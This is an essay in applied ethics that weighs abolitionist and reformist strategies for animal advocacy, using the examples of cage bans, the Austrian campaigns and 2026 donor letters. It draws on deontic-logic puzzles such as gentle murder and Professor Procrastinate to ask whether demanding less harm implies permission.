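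A ban on cages that moves hens into barns does not meet all the conditions. It prohibits something, and Perz accepts that replacing cages with coops where hens can move about satisfies the condition about the institution. Francione tests the next condition by cost. If a rule costs owners much more than they gain from it, it must be protecting the animal for some reason beyond her usefulness. If enough shoppers will pay extra for barn eggs, farmers lose little, and the ban fails this test. The ban would fail even if farmers lost more, because it substitutes one form of confinement for another. The Abolitionist Approach's *The Animal Rights Movement* describes hens in both cages and barns as losing part of their beaks and going to slaughter within two years. The only possible exception Perz mentions is a system that gives hens the territory they would have if nobody took their eggs.

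Joan Dunayer, whose book *Speciesism* Perz was attacking, thinks even this exception is too generous, because no egg farm could give hens such freedom. She also sees little difference between forbidding cages and requiring a certain amount of floor space per hen. In *Advancing Animal Rights*, Dunayer (2007) rejects Perz's charge that she misrepresented Francione. Her point about floor space applies beyond hens, because almost any ban on part of a practice can be redescribed as a regulation of the rest. A ban on addiction experiments, for example, could be called a rule about which experiments people may do. Francione's test therefore depends mostly on its condition against substitutes.

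Wise had a different objection, to the condition that nobody may override the animal's interest. To meet that condition, judges or legislators would have to protect the interest as firmly as a right while the animal remained property. Wise thought it unfair to criticise reformers for failing to win a kind of protection that did not yet exist. He expected judges to give some animals full legal rights before they invented a halfway status.

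Francione's later principles are stricter about campaigns. The second of the six in the 2018 essay is that abolitionists should never promote welfare reforms or single-issue campaigns. A campaign against addiction experiments seems to be a single-issue campaign, so this principle would rule it out, although the 1996 conditions allowed it. The change is smaller than it looks, because even in 1996 he thought there were probably compelling reasons to put education first, since lobbyists need access to government and governments grant it to groups they consider moderate. By 2012 he was leaving bans on animal use to a future movement with enough vegans behind it. The 2018 essay also extends the label "new welfarist" to people who do not campaign for reforms themselves but decline to criticise groups that do.

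Other writers have kept the idea of a test but allow welfare reforms to pass it. Gleckel, Brosofsky and Leahy ask whether a reform harms the industry economically, whether it can advance abolitionist messages, and whether it makes later abolitionist reforms possible. A cage ban could pass their test if it made eggs much more expensive.

### The abolitionist's dilemma

Chiesa, a law professor at Buffalo, raises the problem of the thirsty cow on a larger scale. He imagines a Proposition X that would greatly reduce the suffering of the nine billion chickens that Americans kill for food each year, but would leave them as property and do nothing to stop the killing. Abolitionists who oppose it seem willing to let those chickens suffer for the sake of an abolition that may never come, while those who support it seem to accept a law that treats chickens as property. Chiesa calls this the abolitionist's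 dilemma and thinks abolitionists should support such laws even if that turns abolitionism into a form of welfarism. Garner denies that supporting them concedes anything about the animals' status. Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, summarises Chiesa's paper in *Abolitionism And Welfarism*.

An abolitionist could defend opposing laws like Proposition X by showing that they do not work. Chiesa puts the burden of proof on abolitionists, because it would be surprising if a hen did not suffer less when she had room to turn round. Francione often argues that after two centuries of welfare laws people use more animals than ever. Chiesa answers that they might have used even more without the laws, and that new farming technology is a more obvious cause of the increase. He also cites a 2011 Kansas State University study that linked lower demand for meat to media coverage of animal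 welfare, but the study measured the effect of publicity, not of laws.

Chiesa suspects that abolitionists make these predictions because their principle is unpopular. About 65 per cent of Americans own a dog or cat, and Francione would stop people breeding dogs even if every dog were sure of a loving home. But people can have two independent reasons for the same view. Someone who thinks torture is wrong in itself may also argue that it produces bad intelligence. Chiesa's comparison with prison abolitionists is a better argument. They could sensibly support better conditions for prisoners in the meantime, which suggests that Francione is mistaken in thinking that opponents of a human wrong would never support reforming it.

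The best abolitionist reply is that campaigners can spend their limited time and money on helping animals in ways other than reform. Francione argues that vegan education reduces suffering now, because farmers raise fewer animals when fewer people buy animal products. Someone who spends a Saturday running a vegan food stall instead of collecting signatures against cages is still trying to help hens. Tailent (2015), in *Abolitionism and Incremental Reforms*, adds that reforms will follow by themselves as demand falls. On this view, abolitionists need not object to a reform when it comes, but they should not campaign for it.

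This reply needs evidence too. On the invented figures used earlier, a hen suffers 10 units of harm in a colony cage and 6 in a barn, so a campaign that moved 100,000 hens into barns would prevent 400,000 units. To prevent as much harm with the same money, vegan educators would have to reduce the number of caged hens by 40,000. If each new vegan had been eating the eggs of one hen, that would take 40,000 converts who stayed vegan. Francione estimates that there would be "many hundreds of thousands" more American vegans if animal groups had put a substantial share of their resources into vegan education since the late 1980s. He calls this conservative and points to the tens of millions of dollars that the groups spent on reforms, but he does not show how many people a given amount of education converts.

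Even good evidence for vegan education would resolve the dilemma only where campaigners have to choose how to spend their time or money, and voting takes very little of either. In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which required farmers to give laying hens, veal calves and pregnant pigs enough room to lie down, turn round and stretch their limbs. An abolitionist could have voted for it and still handed out vegan leaflets. Francione opposed the measure, predicting that it would not meaningfully reduce suffering and would make people feel better about exploiting animals. If that prediction was wrong, he could defend his opposition only on principle.

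## The case for reform without endorsement

Martin Balluch, president of the Austrian Association Against Animal Factories (VGT), argues in VGT's *Abolitionism versus Reformism* (2008) that a person can condemn a practice and still press the people who run it to do less harm. He defends campaigns against cages by comparing them to petitions on behalf of jailed animal-rights activists. Supporters ask for vegan meals and an end to isolation cells even though they think the activists should not be in prison at all, and nobody accuses them of endorsing the sentence.

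Reformers give two reasons for supporting reforms to a practice they oppose. They say that reforms would make life better for the hens now in cages, whatever happens to egg farming later, and that reforms bring abolition closer. Either reason can hold without the other. If barns made hens happier but kept egg farming going for an extra fifty years, only concern for today's hens would support the move to barns. Only the hope of abolition would support a tax on eggs that closed half the farms and changed nothing on the rest. Balluch relies entirely on the hope of abolition. He thinks a hen is obviously better off in a barn, but says this has no bearing on whether a campaign will lead to animal rights. The Canadian philosopher David Sztybel thinks that helping animals who are suffering now can be reason enough for a law.

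### Garner on ideals and what to ask for

Robert Garner developed his version over two books. In *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), written with Francione, he separates what ethics requires from what is politically achievable. In the critical review *Animal Rights*, Salzani (2011) reports that Garner gave animals a right not to suffer but no right to life or liberty. Garner advised campaigners to focus on unnecessary suffering, because most people already object to it, and to look for allies whose interests overlap with those of animals.

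At this stage Garner also thought that some uses of animals might be justified, which puts him partly in the humane-use camp. Francione complains in the Abolitionist Approach's *Commentary #22* that Garner equivocates about whether the right is only a right not to suffer "unacceptably". Such a right would protect a hen only from suffering that people decide is too much. Salzani objects that Garner applies ethics to human beings but only political calculation to animals.

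Garner's second book, *A Theory of Justice for Animals* (2013), partly answers Salzani, because it takes its method from a theory about justice between people. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which describes what justice requires if everyone complies and circumstances are favourable, from nonideal theory, which asks how to achieve it when many people will not comply. *From here to Utopia* (Müller, 2022) retells one of Rawls's examples. A state kills its prisoners of war. Its rulers refuse to exchange prisoners, but they would agree to enslave them, because a slave is worth more than a dead soldier. Later the rulers find that getting their own soldiers back is worth even more, and they begin to exchange prisoners. Someone who considers slavery a terrible injustice could support it here for a time, because the prisoners would otherwise die.

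According to Berkey's (2014) review, Garner's ideal, the "enhanced sentience position", gives animals a right not to suffer at human hands and allows people to kill them only for very weighty reasons. A farmer who kills a hen because her laying has slowed has no such reason. For the near future, however, Garner recommends the "sentience position", which forbids making animals suffer for human benefit but does not object to painless killing. He thinks suffering is the most urgent injustice, and he expects the public to resist a right to life much more strongly than a right not to suffer.

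Killing a hen is just as wrong however many people do it, but other people's stubbornness can change what a campaigner ought to demand. This is because what a demand achieves depends on how people respond to it. If everyone would obey a ban on egg farming, a campaigner who asked only for barns would miss the chance to end it, but if almost nobody would obey, asking only for the ban would leave the hens in their cages. In a later chapter in *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Garner complained that philosophers spend too much time on which ideals to accept and too little on which to advocate.

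Rawls required a policy to be politically possible, likely to work and morally permissible, even when people refuse to comply with principles of justice. Francione could accept all three conditions and still say that asking for barns is not permissible. Hiekel and Ach (2025), in *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, relax the permissibility condition. They ask only that a measure be tolerable, meaning that we have good reasons to accept it even though we still object to it. They have in mind projects such as breeding cattle without horns, which would spare calves a painful procedure but help factory farming continue. They reject featherless chickens outright, because the birds cope better with heat but worse with cold, sun and injury.

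Hiekel and Ach doubt that Garner's recommendation is politically possible, because a strict rule against making animals suffer would prohibit the way farmers treat animals now. The rule would prohibit most barns as well as cages, so a follower of Garner who campaigns for barns needs a further, lower stage that the sentience position does not include. Müller thinks Garner has described a compromise without explaining how to reach it, since Garner does not specify who must act or how they should deal with opponents. Someone seeking a compromise with the rulers in Rawls's example would have asked them to exchange some of the prisoners, which they would have refused, and would never have thought of slavery.

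Berkey finds it unclear whether Garner wants campaigners to seek only better laws or to do whatever would reduce suffering most. In the second case, they might sometimes reduce suffering more by paying to move animals out of bad farms than by lobbying.

### The best law available now

In *Animal Rights Law*, Sztybel (2007) accepts animal rights as the goal and considers what campaigners should ask legislators for in the meantime. He compares campaigners to a rescuer at a burning house who can save only one of the animals inside. The rescuer does not deny the other animals' right to life by saving one, just as a campaigner who can get larger enclosures but not abolition does not deny that hens have a right to freedom.

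Sztybel ranks cosmetic changes to the law as the worst option, because they do nothing for animals and may lead people to buy more animal products. Leaving the law unchanged is second worst. A law that substantially reduces suffering is better than either, and a law that protects one of an animal's interests completely, as Francione required in 1996, may be better still if legislators will pass it. Sztybel wants vegan education to continue throughout. He does not believe that society must pass through a fixed series of stages, and he would have it skip any it can.

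This ranking follows from the principle of doing what is best for sentient beings, which he considers more basic than rights. Rights are valuable because they protect those beings, so he thinks it is a mistake to uphold a right when doing so harms the animal. What is best has to be chosen from what is really possible, so abolition is not an option this year if no parliament will vote for it, even if it is the best outcome anyone can imagine.

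Sztybel also attacks Francione's insistence on protecting whole interests. Francione would reject a new enclosure that satisfied only 80 per cent of a hen's interest in moving about. Yet he would support a ban on dehorning cattle even if farmers could still brand them, although such a ban protects only part of the cattle's interest in keeping their bodies intact. Francione could reply that the dehorning ban at least ends one practice entirely, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter to the animals.

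Like Balluch, Sztybel thinks reforms help to bring about abolition. He claims only that welfare laws help animal rights by making a society kinder, as sunshine helps a plant grow without causing it to exist. As evidence, he points out that Sweden banned battery cages and farrowing crates and then announced that it intended to ban fur farms, while China had no welfare laws and few vegans. The comparison is weak, because the two countries differ in many other ways and because people who already care about animals are more likely to pass laws to protect them. But his case for reform does not depend on it, since he thinks relieving animals that are suffering now can justify a law by itself.

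It is harder to know what reforms are possible. That depends partly on what campaigners ask for, because legislators have little reason to offer barns if they expect campaigners to settle for larger cages. When the Austrian government proposed enriched cages for rabbits as a compromise, campaigners refused, and the government agreed to ban rabbit cages from 2012. If campaigners had assumed the compromise was the best law they could get, they would probably have got nothing better.

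### Balluch and the Austrian campaigns

Balluch took part in those Austrian campaigns and concluded from them that most people do whatever their surroundings make easiest. In a 2004 survey, 86 per cent of Austrians wanted a ban on caged hens, but 80 per cent of the eggs Austrians bought came from caged hens. He compares people to balls that roll into a trough. Someone who becomes vegan has to keep pushing uphill, and many eventually roll back, so he would rather move the trough than persuade people one at a time. Between 2005 and 2007 campaigners got Austria's supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and shoppers bought other eggs without changing their minds.

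Because the industry will resist, campaigners must weaken it. In VGT's *Comment* (2008), Balluch argues that a reform moves society towards abolition only if it weakens animal industries or makes their products more expensive or less available. Giving caged animals a little more room at almost no cost to the farmer does not meet this condition. At a 2016 conference, Balluch argued that the movement should aim to free animals from human control rather than to relieve suffering as such.

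The campaigns were confrontational and sometimes violent. From 1996 activists protested outside every show by circuses that used wild animals. Circus workers assaulted some of them, and the movement retaliated with three arson attacks. After six years all these circuses had gone bankrupt, and a 2005 ban on wild animals in circuses met no opposition. The egg industry was too powerful to attack this way, so in three elections activists targeted the conservative party, which opposed a cage ban. They tore down its placards and disrupted its rallies. The day before one provincial vote, the party's leader punched an activist, and Balluch reports that the party then lost half its votes. In 2005 parliament banned all cages for laying hens from 2009, although Francione found on Balluch's own website that farmers could keep using some enriched cages for 15 years.

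Balluch also cites fur farming as a case in which a welfare rule led to abolition. In 1998 six Austrian provinces banned it, while the other three required natural floors for foxes and swimming water for mink. Seven years later a complete ban replaced those rules. But he mentions no such rules in the six provinces that banned fur farming first, so the example does not show that they were a necessary step. Fur farms and circuses were also small businesses that Austria could easily do without. Egg farming, by contrast, continued after its ban. Half of the larger farms closed, but the other half switched to barns, with nine hens per square metre instead of sixteen.

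Francione replied in the Abolitionist Approach's *A “Very New Approach” or Just More New Welfarism?* that reforms usually make animal industries more efficient, and he quoted reformers' own publicity. The Humane Society of the United States had cited research in which moving pregnant sows from crates to groups cut the cost of each piglet by 0.6 per cent and raised the farmer's income by 8 per cent. PETA had recommended killing poultry with gas partly because it would lower labour costs and give the industry more meat. These are good objections to the claim that such campaigns cripple the industry, but not to Balluch's test, which a reform that increases profits would fail. Balluch answered that a ban on fur farms plainly does not benefit fur farmers, and challenged Francione to name a law short of abolition that reformers could never win.

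Francione argued more convincingly that if a reform makes Austrian eggs more expensive, shops can import cheaper ones, and that people who find beef too expensive buy chicken or pork rather than tofu. Balluch had conceded that Austrians bought as much fur after the ban on fur farms as before it. He hoped that enough countries would ban the farms to make an import ban possible.

They also disagreed about the number of hens. Balluch wrote that it had fallen by 35 per cent. Francione found official statistics in which Austrian egg production rose from 89,271 tonnes in 2005 to 90,613 in 2006. Balluch traced these to a count of registered farms, and the egg producers' association told him that many farmers had emptied their sheds without informing the authorities, which might explain the production figure. Balluch did not discuss Francione's other figure, that Austrians ate 236 eggs each in 2006,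 up from 233, though the statisticians may have used the same count of hens to work it out. If Austrians did eat as many eggs as before, farmers abroad were keeping the hens that Austrian farmers no longer kept. In any case, 2006 is too early to judge a ban that took effect in 2009.

### Three tests and a cage ban

Balluch's question, how to tell a reform that leads to further change from one that helps preserve the system, is older than the animal movement. The French social theorist André Gorz took it up in *Strategy for Labor*, a book about trade unions and socialism first published in French in 1964. Gorz called a reform "reformist" if it was limited to what the existing system could comfortably accommodate. A "non-reformist reform" starts from what people need and gives them power they can use to win more. The same demand can be either kind. A programme of new housing would be reformist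 if the government paid private builders and guaranteed their profits, but not if it took over the land and built the homes as a public service.

American prison abolitionists now use Gorz's distinction to decide which changes to support. Critical Resistance, a group that campaigns against prisons and policing, publishes checklists with criteria such as whether a measure reduces the system's funding and reach, and whether it challenges the belief that the system keeps people safe. Releasing prisoners early does well by these criteria, while building a cleaner jail does badly because it gives the authorities new cells to fill. Some abolitionists in New York therefore opposed the city's plan to close the jails on Rikers Island, which included building four new ones.

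A third test comes from the animal movement's debate over how to spend donations from people enriched by AI companies. Collectively Gary (2026), in *Factory Farming 2.0*, objects to charities that develop technology for farms. One charity, Frontier Husbandry, was hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm, where donors would cover the losses from failed experiments that no producer would risk. The essay's "durability test" is whether a project makes the industries that exploit animals "more durable or less durable", regardless of whether it reduces suffering inside them.

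A law that bans cages and leaves farmers to pay for barns would pass Balluch's test, because some farms would close and eggs would cost more. Prison abolitionists would welcome the closures, but they would notice that the barn resembles a new jail, a modern building that its owner will want to keep full. Gorz might have asked who gains power. The ban puts one of the hens' needs above the farmers' costs, but farmers still make every other decision about the hens. An Austrian law that Balluch mentions only in passing does better on this question. It requires each province to fund an animal solicitor, who can see the court papers in animal cases, call witnesses and appeal against verdicts. The solicitor gives animals a permanent advocate, but the office does not by itself make eggs more expensive, so it might fail Balluch's test.

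The durability test can lead to a different conclusion from Balluch's because a smaller industry may last longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 farms have old cages and that each would close in ten years when the cages wore out. The ban closes 35 of them at once, and the other 65 build barns that last thirty years. Balluch would count the 35 closures as progress. But the farms would now operate for a combined 1,950 years instead of 1,000, so the ban has made the industry more durable. If the farmers would have replaced their old cages anyway, the ban may have made the industry less durable.

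Who pays for the barns also makes a difference.

| Test applied to a cage ban | Farmers pay for the barns | The government pays for the barns |
|---|---|---|
| Balluch's | Passes, because costs rise and some farms close | Passes only if running costs rise enough to hurt |
| Gorz's, as prison abolitionists use it | Mixed: fewer farms, but new buildings and little change in who has power | Fails, because public money expands or renews the system |
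| Durability | Depends on how long the caged farms would have lasted | Probably fails, because farmers get new buildings without the debt |

Balluch's test is the easiest to use, since anyone can look up costs and closures within a few years. The durability test is closer to what an abolitionist wants to know, but it requires estimating what farmers would have done without the reform. Gorz's test is the most useful for comparing ways of drafting the same law.

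None of the three tests takes account of the hens' relief. Suppose killing chickens with gas spares them broken bones and saves slaughterhouses money, as PETA maintained. A law requiring gas would fail Balluch's test and the durability test, and probably Gorz's too. Sztybel could still support it if no better law were available, because birds would suffer less this year. Balluch allows that reforms that fail his test "might have their own merits". A reformer who cares about both today's animals and abolition will sometimes have to choose between them, and a test for progress towards abolition can't determine how much weight to give each.

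### The letter against funding cage-free campaigns

Ingrid Newkirk, a co-founder and longtime president of PETA, used to defend welfare reforms as steps toward a larger goal. Francione quotes her as saying that "total victory, like checkmate, cannot be achieved in one move". In September 2026 PETA and Sztybel signed Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), which urges donors with AI money to fund plant-based projects instead of welfare reforms. The founder of Collectively Gary signed it too.

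The letter's reasons are mainly about results. Its signatories want donors to measure success by the reduction in the number of animals in the food system. They expect plant-based campaigns to achieve this and also help with climate change, public health and food security. They say cage-free farming uses more land and hens for the same number of eggs, and emits more greenhouse gases.

PETA had given its own reasons in January. It found little improvement for the hens and complained that cage-free marketing had given shoppers a false impression of "happy" birds. PETA's *It's a Lie* describes nearly all cage-free housing as windowless warehouses full of ammonia. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?*, by contrast, concludes that cage-free systems are better for hens than battery cages. Some of the white paper's supporters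 went further than criticising barns. One endorsement that PETA (2026) published includes a call to "move beyond incremental reforms".

None of this shows that PETA now thinks welfare reforms are wrong in principle. It called the move out of cages "well-intentioned", and in the same year its current president hoped that California's cage-free law would survive. A reformer who decides that barns are hardly better than cages can stop supporting that change without rejecting reform in general. Sztybel ranks cosmetic reforms below no reform at all.

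Sztybel signed the letter without comment, so his reasons are known only from its text. His signature is consistent with his 2007 statement that a pragmatist would not automatically give $100 to a group promoting larger cages, and that he might give it to one promoting veganism.

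## Whether "do it less harmfully" implies "it may be done"

Someone who asks farmers to use barns instead of cages, but believes that nobody should farm hens, can seem to contradict herself. If farmers ought to use barns, it seems to follow that they may keep hens in barns, which she denies. Francione objects to reform campaigns partly because, in his view, they make this concession. Whether they do is partly a question of logic, and philosophers have discussed the same inference since the 1980s using an example about murder.

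### A gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published what looks like a proof that a murderer has a duty to commit murder. The argument belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what people ought to do and what they may do. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, goes through it step by step. Slightly simplified, it runs:

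1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

Few people would dispute line 1, and line 2 seems right too, because a violent murder is worse than a gentle one. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, just as "the street is wet" follows from "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it is raining". To reach line 6, Forrester used a standard rule of deontic logic, which says that if A entails B, then "A ought to happen" entails "B ought to happen". Since "Smith murders Jones gently" entails "Smith murders Jones", the rule implies that if Smith ought to murder Jones gently, he ought to murder Jones. Most systems of deontic logic also assume that nobody ought both to do a thing and not to do it,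 so in those systems line 6 contradicts line 1.

The same steps applied to barns would imply that farmers must keep hens in them, which goes further than Francione's accusation that reformers imply farmers may do so.

Forrester concluded that something was wrong with the logic, not that Smith should murder anyone. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called the argument the deepest paradox of deontic logic, and according to Joaquin there is still no agreement about how to solve it. Philosophers agree that Smith has no duty to murder, but they disagree about which step of the argument to reject.

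### Duties for people who break their duties

Line 2 states a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that applies once someone has broken another duty, or is going to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples. If you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, and if you return a book late, you must pay a fine. We need such duties because people often do wrong, and it still matters what they do about it. A library that fines late borrowers is not permitting late returns.

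One popular repair is to treat the "if" in line 2 as part of the duty. Logicians write O(B|A) for "given A, it ought to be that B". This is true if B happens in the best of the cases in which A happens. Among the cases in which Smith murders Jones, the best are gentle, so O(gentle murder | murder) is true. Among all cases, the best contain no murder, so Smith also ought not to murder. These two statements don't conflict because they are about different sets of cases.

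With this repair, line 4 no longer follows. Smith has a duty to be gentle given that he murders, but we can't drop that condition just because he is going to murder. Yet we sometimes want to drop such a condition. Suppose that on Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and that you will see her on Saturday in any case. If you break the promise, you ought to apologise on Saturday. On Sunday, if you have neither helped nor apologised, it would be odd to describe your duty to apologise as merely conditional. One proposal is that we may drop the condition once you can no longer do anything about it. On Monday you can still keep the promise, so you have no unconditional duty to apologise, even if you already intend to let her down.

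Another proposal, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, distinguishes ideal duties from actual ones. On this view, someone who has decided to break a promise has an ideal duty to keep it but an actual duty to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could then get rid of a duty just by deciding not to fulfil it.

Another repair narrows the scope of "ought" to cover less of the sentence. On this reading, line 4 means that Smith is murdering Jones and that the murder ought to be gentle, so only the gentleness is a duty. But a murder can't be gentle unless it happens, so the rule about entailment seems to bring back the duty to murder. To avoid this, we need to describe the duty without mentioning the murder, for example as a duty to cause Jones no pain, which Smith could fulfil by leaving Jones alone.

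Others widen the scope of the duty instead, so that Smith ought to make the whole sentence "if I murder Jones, I do it gently" true. He can do this by murdering gently or by not murdering. But not murdering also makes "if I murder Jones, I do it brutally" true. So if he ought not to murder, the standard rule gives him a duty to make each sentence true, and on this reading we can't explain why murdering gently is better than murdering brutally.

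Finally, we could reject the rule that takes us from O(A) to O(B). Forrester himself suspected that this rule might be at fault. An older puzzle by the logician Arthur Prior also counts against it. If the good Samaritan ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten, the rule seems to imply that the beating ought to have happened, because helping such a man entails that robbers have beaten him.

But people rely on the rule constantly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a teacher has instructions to open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to open the window. A weaker rule, that a duty to do two things includes a duty to do each, would keep this inference but produce the same paradox, because "Smith murders Jones gently" is logically equivalent to "Smith murders Jones gently and Smith murders Jones".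 The paradox remains unless we also deny that equivalent sentences describe the same duty.

Joaquin's own solution is that "ought" applies to commands rather than facts. He holds that no duty follows from the fact that murdering gently is a kind of murdering. But he accepts that some commands entail others, as "go and clean your room" entails "go to your room". "Murder Jones gently" seems to entail "murder Jones" in the same way, so his solution may not remove the paradox.

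Conditional obligation is the most useful of these repairs for practical arguments. It preserves both claims we wanted to make about Smith. Its drawback is that we have to ask when a condition is settled, but that question is worth asking anyway.

### From murder to slaughter

An abolitionist may believe that farmers ought not to slaughter hens, but that if they do, they ought to stun the hens first. Farmers do slaughter hens, and stunning a hen and then slaughtering her entails slaughtering her, so by Forrester's steps, farmers ought to slaughter hens. If this reasoning were sound, a bystander who begged a murderer to be quick would be saying that the murder was right. The reasoning is unsound on all of the repairs, so a person can call for stunning and condemn slaughter without contradicting herself. The implication claim is therefore false as a claim about logic.

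A demand can be worded to avoid the problem altogether. "Keep your hens in barns" requires a farmer to keep hens, but "do not keep hens in cages" doesn't, because a farmer who sells his flock also complies. A cage ban leaves barn farming legal, but barn farming was legal before the ban.

Campaigners sometimes go beyond conditional demands such as "If you keep hens, don't cage them." A campaigner who says "Barn eggs are the responsible choice" is calling barn eggs acceptable. Giving a company an award for its barns is more ambiguous, since people give awards both for doing well and for improving.

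Nobody would take Forrester's "murder him gently" as permission, because everyone knows that murder is wrong. But most people already believe that eating eggs is fine, and may take a campaign against cages as confirmation. Francione can therefore give up the claim about logic and argue instead that reform campaigns usually leave this impression, which requires evidence about how audiences react. Reformers can also try to counter the impression, as Animal Equality did when it praised Noble's pledge and asked people not to eat eggs.

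### What people could do and what they will do

Reformers assume that farmers will go on keeping hens. Abolitionists sometimes find this defeatist, since everyone involved could stop. Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a person's duties depend on what she could do later or on what she would in fact do.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made him famous in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. In Jackson and Pargetter's version, a journal invites Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one. If he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could, which is the worst outcome.

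Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, while actualists think he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst result. A friend who knew Procrastinate's habits would advise him to decline, however much was at stake, and the friend seems to be right. Possibilists can answer with a conditional duty like Smith's. Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline. They add that the best advice to give someone does not always match what he ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he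 ought to.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being lazy. It also seems to give him duties he can't fulfil together. He ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write the review, because that would be better than declining. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he wouldn't write it, so he would have no reason to decline.

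A legislator who wants to end egg farming might have the deciding vote on a cage ban, while a bill to end egg farming would get only ten votes. She can't make her colleagues support that bill, so actualists and possibilists agree that ending egg farming is not among her options. What matters to a possibilist, as Michael Zimmerman puts it, is "what one can control". If the cage ban would do more good than no law, both will want her to vote for it. Garner's nonideal theory likewise treats other people's refusal as a fact that a campaigner has to plan around. But the members of her parliament could end egg farming together, so the parliament may be failing in its duty even while she does hers.

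The two views disagree about the legislator only when her own later conduct is in doubt. Suppose the cage ban would do good if she spent the next ten years pressing for abolition, but would otherwise entrench egg farming and do more harm than good. She could keep pressing, but would in fact move on to other causes. A possibilist thinks she ought to vote for the ban and keep pressing, while an actualist thinks she ought to vote against it. So an abolitionist who warns reformers that they will lose interest once the cages are gone is reasoning as an actualist, and the warning counts against reform only if it is true of those reformers.

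A farmer with worn-out cages can't use the legislator's reasoning to argue that a barn is the best he can do because he isn't going to close the farm. He could close it today. His refusal is a choice he is making now, so he can't treat it as an obstacle like other people's votes. If closing would have the best results, actualists and possibilists will agree that he ought to close. It is still true that, given that he won't close, he ought to build the barn, so a campaigner can ask him to build it without excusing his refusal to close.

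The actualist and the possibilist would disagree about an earlier choice. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the kind of case that divides them. A person could do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly worst, but if he did it, he would do it badly. Suppose someone offers a farmer a hundred young hens. He could afford to keep them on good pasture until they die of old age, which would be best for them. If he refuses, they will go to a rather crowded sanctuary. If he accepts, he will slaughter them when their laying slows. An actualist thinks he ought to refuse them, and a possibilist thinks he ought to take them and let them live. Once he has them and their laying has slowed, however, his choice no longer depends on a prediction about what he will do later. He can kill them or spare them, and if sparing them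 is better, both views require him to spare them.

### Saving one person when you could save two

The farmer might instead argue that he had no duty to keep any hens. By keeping some and treating them well, he would say, he did more for them than he had to, and so did nothing wrong. The "All or Nothing Problem", a puzzle the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017, casts doubt on this kind of defence.

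A building is about to collapse on two people. You can stay outside, go in and save one person, or go in and save both. If you go in, you will lose your arms, however many you save. Staying outside seems permissible, because losing your arms is a great sacrifice, but saving only one person seems wrong, because you could save the other as well without losing anything more.

Horton also found it obvious that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that you ought to save nobody rather than save only one. If you dislike one of the two people and will not save her, but are willing to give up your arms for the other, you would then seem to have a moral reason not to go in. The person you were willing to save would die so that you could avoid acting wrongly.

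Horton's solution is that staying outside is permissible only for people unwilling to make the sacrifice. Since you are willing to lose your arms to save one person, you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out the odd result that this view requires less of less generous people. Suppose two people stay outside, one who was willing to give up his arms but decided in the end to keep them, and one who never considered it. On Horton's view, only the willing person acted wrongly.

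Pummer rejects Horton's principle instead. In his counterexample, you can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press a second button that saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. Pressing either button will drop you into red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You are permitted to do nothing, but it is wrong to press the button that needlessly lets a child lose a foot. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you ought to save both people in the building or neither, but that if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. Edward also challenges Horton's principle in *Farewell to arms?*.

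Pummer insists that, in this puzzle, saving only one person is wrong, even though it is better than saving nobody and saving nobody is permissible. An act can therefore be better than a permissible alternative without being permissible itself, contrary to the assumption behind the farmer's defence.

Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why the rescuer's freedom to stay outside doesn't permit her to go in and save only one person. Only the risk to her arms gives her a right not to help, so once she has decided to give them up, she has no excuse for leaving the second person behind. Similarly, the money and work involved in keeping hens may explain why nobody has to keep them, but they don't excuse a farmer who throws his hens into crates by their legs if he could lift them in just as quickly.

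The comparison with the rescuer doesn't settle whether the farmer may slaughter his hens. He has to provide feed and space to keep a hen alive after her laying has slowed, whereas the rescuer could save the second person without giving up anything more. On the other hand, the farmer kills the hen, while the rescuer who saves one person only fails to help the other. We would still need McMahan's comparison of interests, or a right not to be killed, to establish that this killing is wrong. The puzzle shows only that the farmer can't escape the question by pointing out that he might never have kept hens.

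The next best option is not always better than doing nothing, either. In another of Pummer's cases, you can sacrifice both your arms to save either a young stranger's left arm or that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm shows such disregard for the dying child that, if you will not save the life, perhaps you ought to do nothing. An abolitionist might say the same of a reform so small that it insults the animals.

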